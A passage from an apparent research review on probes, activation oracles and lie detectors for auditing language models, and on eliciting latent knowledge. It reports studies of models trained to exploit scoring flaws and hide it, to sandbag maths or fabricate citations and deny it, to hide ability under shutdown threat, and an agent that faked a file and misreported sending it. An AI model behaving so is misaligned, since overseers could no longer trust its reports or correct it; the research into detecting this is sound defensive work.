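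An auditor would also like to know when an oracle is unsure. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested four oracles with 8 to 27 billion parameters on secret words. The oracles were right 17% to 65% of the time. Their own confidence ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100, were uninformative. In one pair of examples, an oracle gave 100 for both a right answer and a wrong one.

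Asking the same question twenty times worked better. In that pair, 75% of the repeated answers agreed on the right word and 10% agreed on the wrong one. If the auditor can list the possible answers, comparing the probabilities the oracle gives them works better still. This should suit the question of whether a model suspects it is being tested, which has only two possible answers. But the researchers studied only secret words, so an oracle that ranks 20 nouns correctly may still be badly calibrated about a model's suspicions.

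### Independent checks

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using descriptions to generate hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses in other ways. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one case, the descriptions referred to Russian well before the model replied, and even before the user mentioned vodka. This led the researchers to suspect a fault in the training data, where they found prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the replies.

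In another case, the researchers gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. The researchers confirmed this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributed to an output.

Anthropic also tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. An automated auditor had to discover the common cause of the model's odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time with other tools. The autoencoder began as a copy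 of the model under investigation. This arrangement had created blind spots in oracles, but here it did not prevent the autoencoder from revealing the cause. The result depended on the layer, as an autoencoder trained on a later one mentioned some of the individual habits but not their cause.

These checks show that the descriptions can lead researchers to real facts. Šekrst and Geld reply that such checks are possible mainly for ordinary behaviour. A researcher can search the training data for mistranslated prompts, but has no comparable record of what a released model suspected. The evidence for evaluation awareness consists of the three manipulations, which do not distinguish suspecting a test from recognising that a prompt is artificial.

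The verbaliser also generates hundreds of tokens for each activation it describes, so applying it to every token of a long transcript is impractical. A linear probe takes far less compute to run, but it can detect only what researchers trained it to find.

Anthropic nevertheless expects to need such tools more, because models are doing more of their thinking without writing it down (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning text is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey says this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that monitor a model's activations directly.

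## What a gap between probe and report can show

A probe's estimate can differ from a model's answer because the model is hiding something, the probe is unreliable, the question is unclear or the model is bad at answering. The difference alone does not show which explanation is right, so each needs its own test.

### Disagreement on yes-or-no questions

Suppose a probe gets 75% of a set of yes-or-no questions right, and the model's own answers are right 70% of the time. The five-point difference might look like the share of questions where the model has the right answer internally but gives the wrong one. If the two make their errors independently, the results look like this:

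| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Probe right | 52.5% | 22.5% |
| Probe wrong | 17.5% | 7.5% |

The probe and the model disagree on 40% of the questions. The probe alone is right on 22.5% and the model alone on 17.5%, so the probe's accuracy is five points higher. That gap doesn't measure how often the model represents a truth it doesn't state.

In practice the errors may not be independent. With the same two accuracies, the probe and the model could disagree on as few as 5% of the questions if the probe is right whenever the model is. They could disagree on as many as 55% if they never miss the same question. Readers therefore can't tell how often the two disagree from a study that reports only their accuracies.

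A guess between two answers is right half the time, so the 22.5% isn't a count of hidden truths either. A probe that has good evidence on half of the questions and effectively guesses on the rest will reach 75% accuracy, and a third of the questions that only it gets right will be lucky guesses. To learn more, researchers have to look at how confident the probe and the model are on each question.

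### The taxonomy of disagreements

Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, did this for two early language models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. In their example, a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.70 when asked whether Sting is a police officer, while a linear probe favours "no". Several earlier papers had compared such cases to lying. Liu and colleagues instead sorted them by confidence:

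- *Confabulation*: the model is confident and wrong, and the probe is unsure.
- *Heterogeneity*: the probe and the model are good at different questions, so one is confident and right where the other is unsure.
- *"Deception"*: the model is confident and wrong, and the probe is confident and right. The researchers kept this word from earlier work and made no claim about the model's intentions.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for GPT-J on three sets of questions. It includes results for a weighted average of the probe's probabilities and the model's.

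| Questions | Model's answers | Probe | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, general knowledge | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| SciQ, school science | 84.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| CREAK, true and false claims | 50.4 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

On BoolQ and SciQ, the model was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse, and confident contradictions were rare. The weighted average of the two did better on SciQ than the probe alone, so the model's answers contained information that the probe missed. That would be surprising if the probe were simply detecting correct answers that the model represented internally but withheld.

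Many cases of "deception" appeared only on CREAK, where the probe also made many errors. GPT-J's answers on CREAK were no better than guessing, which suggests that the question did not work. Liu and colleagues used one question wording for each dataset and believe that better wordings would change the results, especially on CREAK.

Much of the probe's advantage came from calibration. A source is well calibrated if the answers it gives a 70% probability are right 70% of the time. Suppose a model gives each of its answers a probability of 95% but only 60% of them are right, while the probe gives the same answers a probability of 60%. The two then differ by 35 percentage points on every question, although they always favor the same answer. Researchers can check for this by fitting a correction to the model's probabilities on one set of questions and measuring the gap that remains on another.

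The probe also had the benefit of training. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT2-XL on questions with their answers, the model outperformed the probe by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK. The probe stayed ahead only on BoolQ, by 1.7 points.

### Six explanations and their tests

The taxonomy describes the pattern of a disagreement, but the same pattern can have several causes. A confident contradiction could come from a model concealing the answer or misunderstanding the question. The table lists six explanations for a report gap.

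| Explanation | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The probe did the inference itself | Train the same probe on a control task, on the raw input or on an untrained network | The probe does about as well there |
| The information is present but unused | Steer the decoded content or remove it | The model's answers and actions hardly change |
| The model read the question differently | Reword the question | The gap depends on the wording |
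| Only the calibration differs | Correct both sets of probabilities on separate questions | The gap disappears |
| The model cannot access the content | Plant known content and ask about it when nothing is at stake | The model fails to report it |
| The model withholds the content | Change what disclosure costs the model | The gap opens when disclosure is costly and closes when it is free |

A gap between probe and report can have more than one explanation. In the poker study by Sobotka and colleagues, the probe was trained on labelled examples and the model had no chance to reason before answering, and both probably widened the gap.

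### Control tasks

A flexible probe can learn to compute an answer that the network never computed. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). A control task replaces the real labels with arbitrary ones. For example, researchers give every word a random category, which it keeps wherever it appears, and train the probe to predict these categories. The network cannot have represented them, because the researchers made them up. A probe that predicts them well must have learned the list itself. The *selectivity* of a probe is

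$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

In poker, researchers could assign a random code number from 1 to 20 to each card that the model itself might hold. If a probe is right 60% of the time about the opponent's card and 55% of the time about the code, its selectivity, the difference between the two, is only 5 points. Most of the probe's success could then come from its own ability to learn.

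A control task is a harder control than the random labels that Boppana and colleagues used for their attention probe, because its codes recur in the test data, so a probe that has memorised them will score well on it.

A simple baseline can show whether the answer was easy to predict from the input, which a control task cannot. For example, the predictor that saw only the game record nearly matched the probe on an opponent's strategy. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) used an even simpler baseline. The researchers had fine-tuned models to avoid certain ingredients in dishes, and a probe predicted from the activations whether the model would leave an ingredient out. The probe did only 6.4 percentage points better than a predictor based solely on how often the model left out each ingredient, and it had this advantage for only two of the five ingredients.

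Training raised the models' compliance from 4% to 90%, but their score for listing their constraints on request fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5. Another kind of self-report was more accurate than the probe. The same models' reports could therefore be worse or better than the probe, depending on what the researchers asked.

### What a truth probe measures

Many studies look for a general signal of truth instead of a particular fact, such as the identity of a card. Levinstein and Herrmann objected to this approach in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). They tested two well-known methods and found that probes trained on plain statements could fail on negated ones.

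They also argued that labelled examples cannot single out truth, because other properties correlate with it. If every true sentence in the training data is also one that most people accept, a probe for popular acceptance will score just as well as a probe for truth. The two probes would differ on common misconceptions. It would be important to find a model that repeats a misconception while its activations represent the truth, but a probe trained on such data is least trustworthy in these cases. Sturgeon and colleagues had a similar worry about their own truth probe.

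In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein set out four requirements for calling an internal representation belief-like:

- *Accuracy*: the decoded answers are mostly right on subjects where the model should have true beliefs.
- *Coherence*: the decoded beliefs fit together. If the probability that the opponent's card is above 10 is 0.7, the probability that it is 10 or lower should be 0.3.
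- *Uniformity*: the same way of reading the activations works across subjects, so a probe trained on geography also works on sport.
- *Use*: the representation guides what the model does.

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four with linear probes. Large models did well on accuracy. Steering along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behaviour, which is evidence that the models use what the probes detect. Probes trained on varied data found directions that worked across subjects, but coherence was only moderate. Results were particularly encouraging for probes that read single attention heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have beliefs under some philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism, which defines a belief by the role it plays.

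Coherence matters most for measuring a report gap. If a probe gives 0.80 to a statement and 0.40 to its opposite, the two probabilities add up to 1.20, so at least one is wrong. A difference of 0.20 between this probe's output and the model's answer would mean very little.

Researchers need to test separately whether an agent uses a decoded belief to act and whether it uses it to report. Suppose they steer the decoded belief in a T-maze from "up" to "down", and the agent turns down but still answers "up" when asked. The agent then uses this information to move but produces its answer in some other way. If neither the turn nor the answer changes, the result is hard to interpret, as with the weak steering results in poker.

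### Questions with more than one meaning

A model can answer honestly and still appear to have a report gap if it understood the question differently from the researchers. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, list several ways to interpret a question about an uncertain quantity. Suppose a poker model gives a probability of 0.4 to the opponent's card being an 18, 0.3 to a 5 and 0.3 to a 6. If someone asks which card the opponent holds, the model could honestly reply:

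- "I don't know", if the question is whether it believes in one particular card;
- the three probabilities, if the question is how likely each card is;
- 10.5, if the question is about the average;
- 18, if the question is about its best guess.

Sobotka and colleagues reduced this problem by asking for the most likely card. But the answer to even an apparently simple question can depend on a single word. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) asked the standard version of Llama 3.3 70B a series of yes-or-no questions. It answered yes to "Do you have a hidden objective?" and no to "Do you have a secret objective?" A version that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in a scoring system gave the same two answers. This second version also agreed that it had a secret objective to take over the world, which nobody had trained into it.

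An auditor testing this trained version would record a false denial if they asked only about a "secret" objective, but a confession if they asked only about a "hidden" one. The standard model gave the same answer to each question, so the auditor could learn little from either.

A question's wording can also affect a probe that reads the activations while the model answers. Cooney and colleagues trained one such probe on replies to "Did you lie in the last message?" and two others on replies to questions about whether the model had been honest or truthful. Across all the models, typical accuracy differed little between the probes, at 0.82, 0.79 and 0.79. For DeepSeek-V3.2, however, it was 0.87 with "lie", 0.73 with "honest" and 0.78 with "truthful".

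### Content the model cannot report

In the injection experiments, models sometimes denied that a planted concept was present when other tools could detect it, even though they had nothing to gain by denying it.

In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) gave models example questions in which a star always marked the right answer, then starred a wrong answer in a new question. Models often chose the starred answer and defended it with arguments about the subject, without mentioning the star. The researchers first labelled these explanations as lies. They later pointed out that the computation that produces the explanation may have no information about the star's influence, in which case the model is not hiding anything.

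The researchers also found that models recognised lies better when asked whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied than when asked "Did you lie?" This fits the idea that models lack access to the causes of their own answers, since they don't need that access to judge a transcript. The gap could also reflect reluctance, and the researchers suggest that a model playing a role may avoid breaking character when asked about itself.

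A model may also not know the answer. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adapted a technique in which police show a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and look for a stronger reaction to it. Dingeto gave models a question with its candidate answers and read from their activations which candidate they recognised as correct. Across eight models, the method's balanced accuracy was 0.70 to 0.87, compared with 0.28 to 0.40 for questions whose answers the models did not know. Chance with four candidates is 0.25.

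The test's accuracy was 0.85 to 0.93 when models concealed an answer because of a prompt or training. Accuracy fell to the level for unknown answers when researchers removed the knowledge from the model, so the test can distinguish a hidden answer from a missing one. It works only if the auditor can include the right answer among the candidates, and recognition in the activations does not show whether the model could have reported the answer if it had tried.

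### Withholding and the cost of disclosure

An agent that withholds a fact for a reason should share it when the reason goes away. So if withholding explains the gap between probe and report, the gap should appear when disclosure would disadvantage the agent and disappear when it would not. The other explanations give no reason to expect this pattern.

Suppose a probe shows that a poker model gives a probability of 0.80 to its opponent holding a high card. Researchers ask the model about the card twice, in separate copies of the same hand. In one copy nobody else will see the answer. In the other, the opponent will see it before the next bet, so a truthful answer would give away the model's reading of the hand. Three causes would give different results:

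| Cause | Decoded and stated belief, answer private | Decoded and stated belief, answer visible to opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding | 0.80 and 0.80 | 0.80 and 0.50 |
| Failed self-report | 0.80 and 0.50 | 0.80 and 0.50 |
| Changed belief | 0.80 and 0.80 | 0.50 and 0.50 |

A researcher who compared only the stated beliefs could not tell whether a model was withholding its belief or had changed it. Hopkins and colleagues raise the possibility of a changed belief in role-play, where a model speaking for a company may adopt the company's view of a product recall for as long as the role lasts.

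A model that has learned always to deny something, such as the one Cywiński and colleagues trained to conceal its belief about the user's gender, will deny it even when disclosure carries no penalty. Withholding may therefore still explain a gap between probe and report that never closes.

A gap that appears under pressure may be a reflex. Hopkins and colleagues repeat an earlier comparison with a stick insect, which misleads observers without planning to. A threatening prompt might similarly trigger a familiar kind of denial. Researchers could test this with an equally forceful prompt that rewards disclosure. If the gap appears there too, the cause is probably the pressure rather than what the agent stands to lose by disclosing.

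Several benchmarks now include part of this design. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), the model plays a customer-service agent whose employer prefers not to pay a refund. Before the conversation, the model answers a neutral question about whether the customer is entitled to one. The benchmark counts only the cases the model answers correctly, so ignorance cannot explain a later false claim. A control condition removes the incentive to deny the refund and measures how often the model still makes false claims.

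Hopkins and colleagues also asked a neutral question first and then applied pressure. In one of their settings, a chess model is told that it will be shut down and deleted if its rating goes above 1,200, and then has to choose a move. In the scenarios where models had a reason to hide an ability, more than 76% of responses counted as lies for every model. The rate stayed below about 32% when the pressure was a user's mistaken opinion. The tasks differ in other ways, so the consequences of showing the ability may not be the only reason for the difference in rates.

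The labels are also uncertain. When a second model reviewed them with full information, about a quarter changed. Many apparent cases of flattery turned out to be random variation between answers.

### Deception probes

The studies with incentives mostly compare what models say in two conditions. To test whether the activations still contain the truth, researchers can add a *deception probe*, a classifier trained on activations to distinguish honest responses from deceptive ones. The probe scores responses for deception but does not identify the concealed fact.

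Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, trained such probes on contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive, and on simple role-play. They reported that the probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses when the threshold was set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses. Cooney and colleagues later found that the released code set this threshold incorrectly, because it pooled the scores of individual tokens instead of first averaging them for each response. After they corrected the error, the detection rate on the role-play set fell from 96% to 73.2%.

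Cooney and colleagues then compared lies they had prompted models to tell with lies they had trained models to tell. They trained two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models, for example, to fabricate citations or do badly at mathematics, and to deny it. The table gives the median balanced accuracy, where 0.5 is chance.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe in the style of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | 0.85 | 0.52 |
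| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Part of the drop comes from the threshold. The first probe still ranked trained lies above honest answers 75% of the time, but a threshold based on ordinary chat did not separate them. A judge model that read the chain of thought did best on the trained lies, at 0.82. This comparison favours the judge, because the researchers kept only lies where the chain of thought revealed the belief.

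This selection is hard to avoid because proving that a model is lying requires showing that it believes something else, which is already a kind of lie detection. Every test of this sort therefore leaves out lies that no existing method can verify. Without such verification, the labels may be wrong. For example, Cywiński and colleagues had trained a model to treat users as female, but Cooney and colleagues found that it assumed a male user in 23% of new situations, so its belief was less stable than its denials suggested.

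Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, got much better results with more data and larger probes. They trained the probes on about 153,000 conversations, reading six layers and many tokens at once. They tested them on eight models, seven from Cooney and colleagues and one of their own, asking each about a goal it had and goals it did not have. The AUC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight.

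The models' own answers were just as informative as the probe. Researchers asked "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead of reading only the chosen word. This method had a median AUC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe. The models denied their goals in words, but the probe had almost no advantage once the researchers used these probabilities. Hopkins and colleagues similarly found that Qwen3 235B could identify its own lies almost perfectly when asked (AUC 0.98 to 0.99).

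### The same denial, true or false

The model that Hollinsworth and colleagues trained comes closest to a controlled comparison. When the system prompt says the user is a business customer, the model steers questions about computer chips towards a fictional supplier called Bird Labs. When the prompt says the user is on the free plan, it behaves like the original model. It denies having this goal to both groups of users, but the denial is false only for business customers.

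The probe flagged 94% of the denials to business customers and 2% of the denials to free users, at a false-alarm rate of 2%, so it must respond to something other than the wording of the denial. This comparison shows that a probe can distinguish a true denial from a false one. It does not test the prediction about withholding, because it varies whether the goal is active but not the consequences for the model of admitting the goal.

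The result also means that an auditor who talked to this model only as a free user would learn nothing about its goal. Context also mattered for another model, which had learned to do badly at mathematics. The probe hardly detected its denials (AUC 0.63) until the researchers put an example of the behaviour into the conversation, which raised the AUC to 0.93.

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) varies the pressure on the agent by pairing each of its 477 tasks with a matched version without the pressure. The tasks involve everyday applications such as email and shopping. In one, the agent has to forward a return label to a friend, but the attachment is unreadable. One agent told the user about the problem. Another made its own text file, sent it under the original file name and reported that it had sent the printable label.

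The researchers also trained probes to detect misleading reports. They replayed the conversations through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained the probes on that model's activations rather than the agents' own. Such a probe might detect conversations that contain a misleading report, but it cannot show what the agent represented when writing the report.

Even a probe with a high detection rate will raise many false alarms when lies are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 reports are lies. A probe that detects 94% of the lies and wrongly flags 2% of the honest reports will flag 94 lies and 198 honest reports, so about two thirds of its alarms will be false.

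Detection also depends on the examples used to train the probe. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that matching the training data to the type of deception helps. On one set of questions about known facts, matching raised the AUC from 0.374, which is worse than guessing, to 0.697. An auditor who does not know what kind of deception to expect cannot match the training data to it.

No study in this group holds the fact constant, changes only how much disclosing it would disadvantage the model, and compares the same model's decoded and stated beliefs in both conditions. So the prediction that would best identify withholding is still largely untested.

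### The impossibility of eliciting latent knowledge

Instead of detecting a gap, developers could train models to report what they believe. Christiano, Cotra and Xu described the problem of how to do this in 2021 and called it eliciting latent knowledge. Here, *latent* refers to variables that developers cannot observe directly, so they cannot check the model's answers about them.

Friedl and colleagues put the problem in mathematical form. Let $Y$ be the variable in question, $D$ the agent's answer and $x$ what the agent has observed. An answer is *truthful* if $D = Y$. It is *honest* if it is the agent's own best guess:

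$$D = \arg\max_{y}\ \Pr\nolimits_{A}(Y = y \mid x)$$

Here $\Pr_A$ is the probability according to the agent's model of the world, which may be wrong. If a football referee relies on a linesman who is right 99% of the time, the referee will sometimes make a wrong call that is honest but not truthful. The definition covers only the agent's best guess, not its confidence, so an agent that answers "up" is honest whether its belief in "up" is 0.51 or 0.99.

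An agent is *robustly capable* if it chooses the best policy for its goal under every change in the environment's probabilities. Friedl and colleagues show that, in suitable environments, a sufficiently capable agent with enough information is honest exactly when it is truthful. Rewarding true answers therefore encourages honesty wherever someone can check them.

The difficulty is that the reward comes from an evaluator, who gives a point when the agent's answer matches the evaluator's own best guess, $E$. An agent can earn these points by reporting its beliefs or by predicting the evaluator. Friedl and colleagues call the second kind of agent an *evaluation simulator* and prove two results about it:

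- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent will be an evaluation simulator.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an evaluation simulator, provided that the training method is indifferent between agents that do equally well in training.

The proof of the second result compares two goals. Suppose an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or faulty, and all the training examples are simple enough for the engineer to label correctly. The agent's goal could be to give the true label or to give the engineer's label. Both goals lead to the same answers and the same reward on the training examples, so training doesn't favour either one. When code has a subtle fault that the engineer would miss, an honest agent answers "faulty", while an evaluation simulator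 answers "correct" even though it has found the fault.

An evaluation simulator shows a gap between probe and report wherever the evaluator would be wrong, even if the true answer would do the agent no harm. As another test, researchers could tell the model that the engineer has since found the fault. An evaluation simulator should then change its answer to "faulty", although its own evidence about the code is the same as before.

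### What the theorem assumes and what escapes it

Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables, that each question refers clearly to one of them, and that the agent makes no mistakes about what it observes. They also give the evaluator an accurate model of the world, so the evaluator's errors come only from missing information. These assumptions simplify the problem, so dropping them is unlikely to make honesty easier to guarantee in practice. The first result also requires, among other conditions, that the agent's answer affect the score only directly, not by changing other things that influence the score.

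The most important assumption is indifference. The second result is that training may produce an evaluation simulator, with no probability given. It does not apply to a training method that favours honest agents, for example because honest reporting is easier for a network to learn than predicting an evaluator. This could be true of some networks without proof, but developers could not rely on it without evidence. The theorem also does not apply to an evaluator that never makes mistakes in any situation, though such an evaluator would hardly need the agent's knowledge.

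The theorem covers training that depends only on the agent's behaviour. Developers could also use the agent's activations, for instance by rewarding answers that match a decoded belief. Friedl and colleagues suggest feedback from interpretability methods as future work. But the decoded belief would have to be right on questions that people cannot check, and training a probe on human labels leaves the same ambiguity as training the agent. The probe may learn to predict the truth or what the labeller would say, and the two are identical on every example the labeller gets right.

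Cundy and Gleave reported in 2025 that using a lie detector in training can also change the model, either making it more honest or teaching it to evade the detector. According to *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), the outcome depends on the reward model, which scores responses during training. If the reward model scores deceptive responses that the detector missed higher than honest ones, training pushes the model being trained towards deception.
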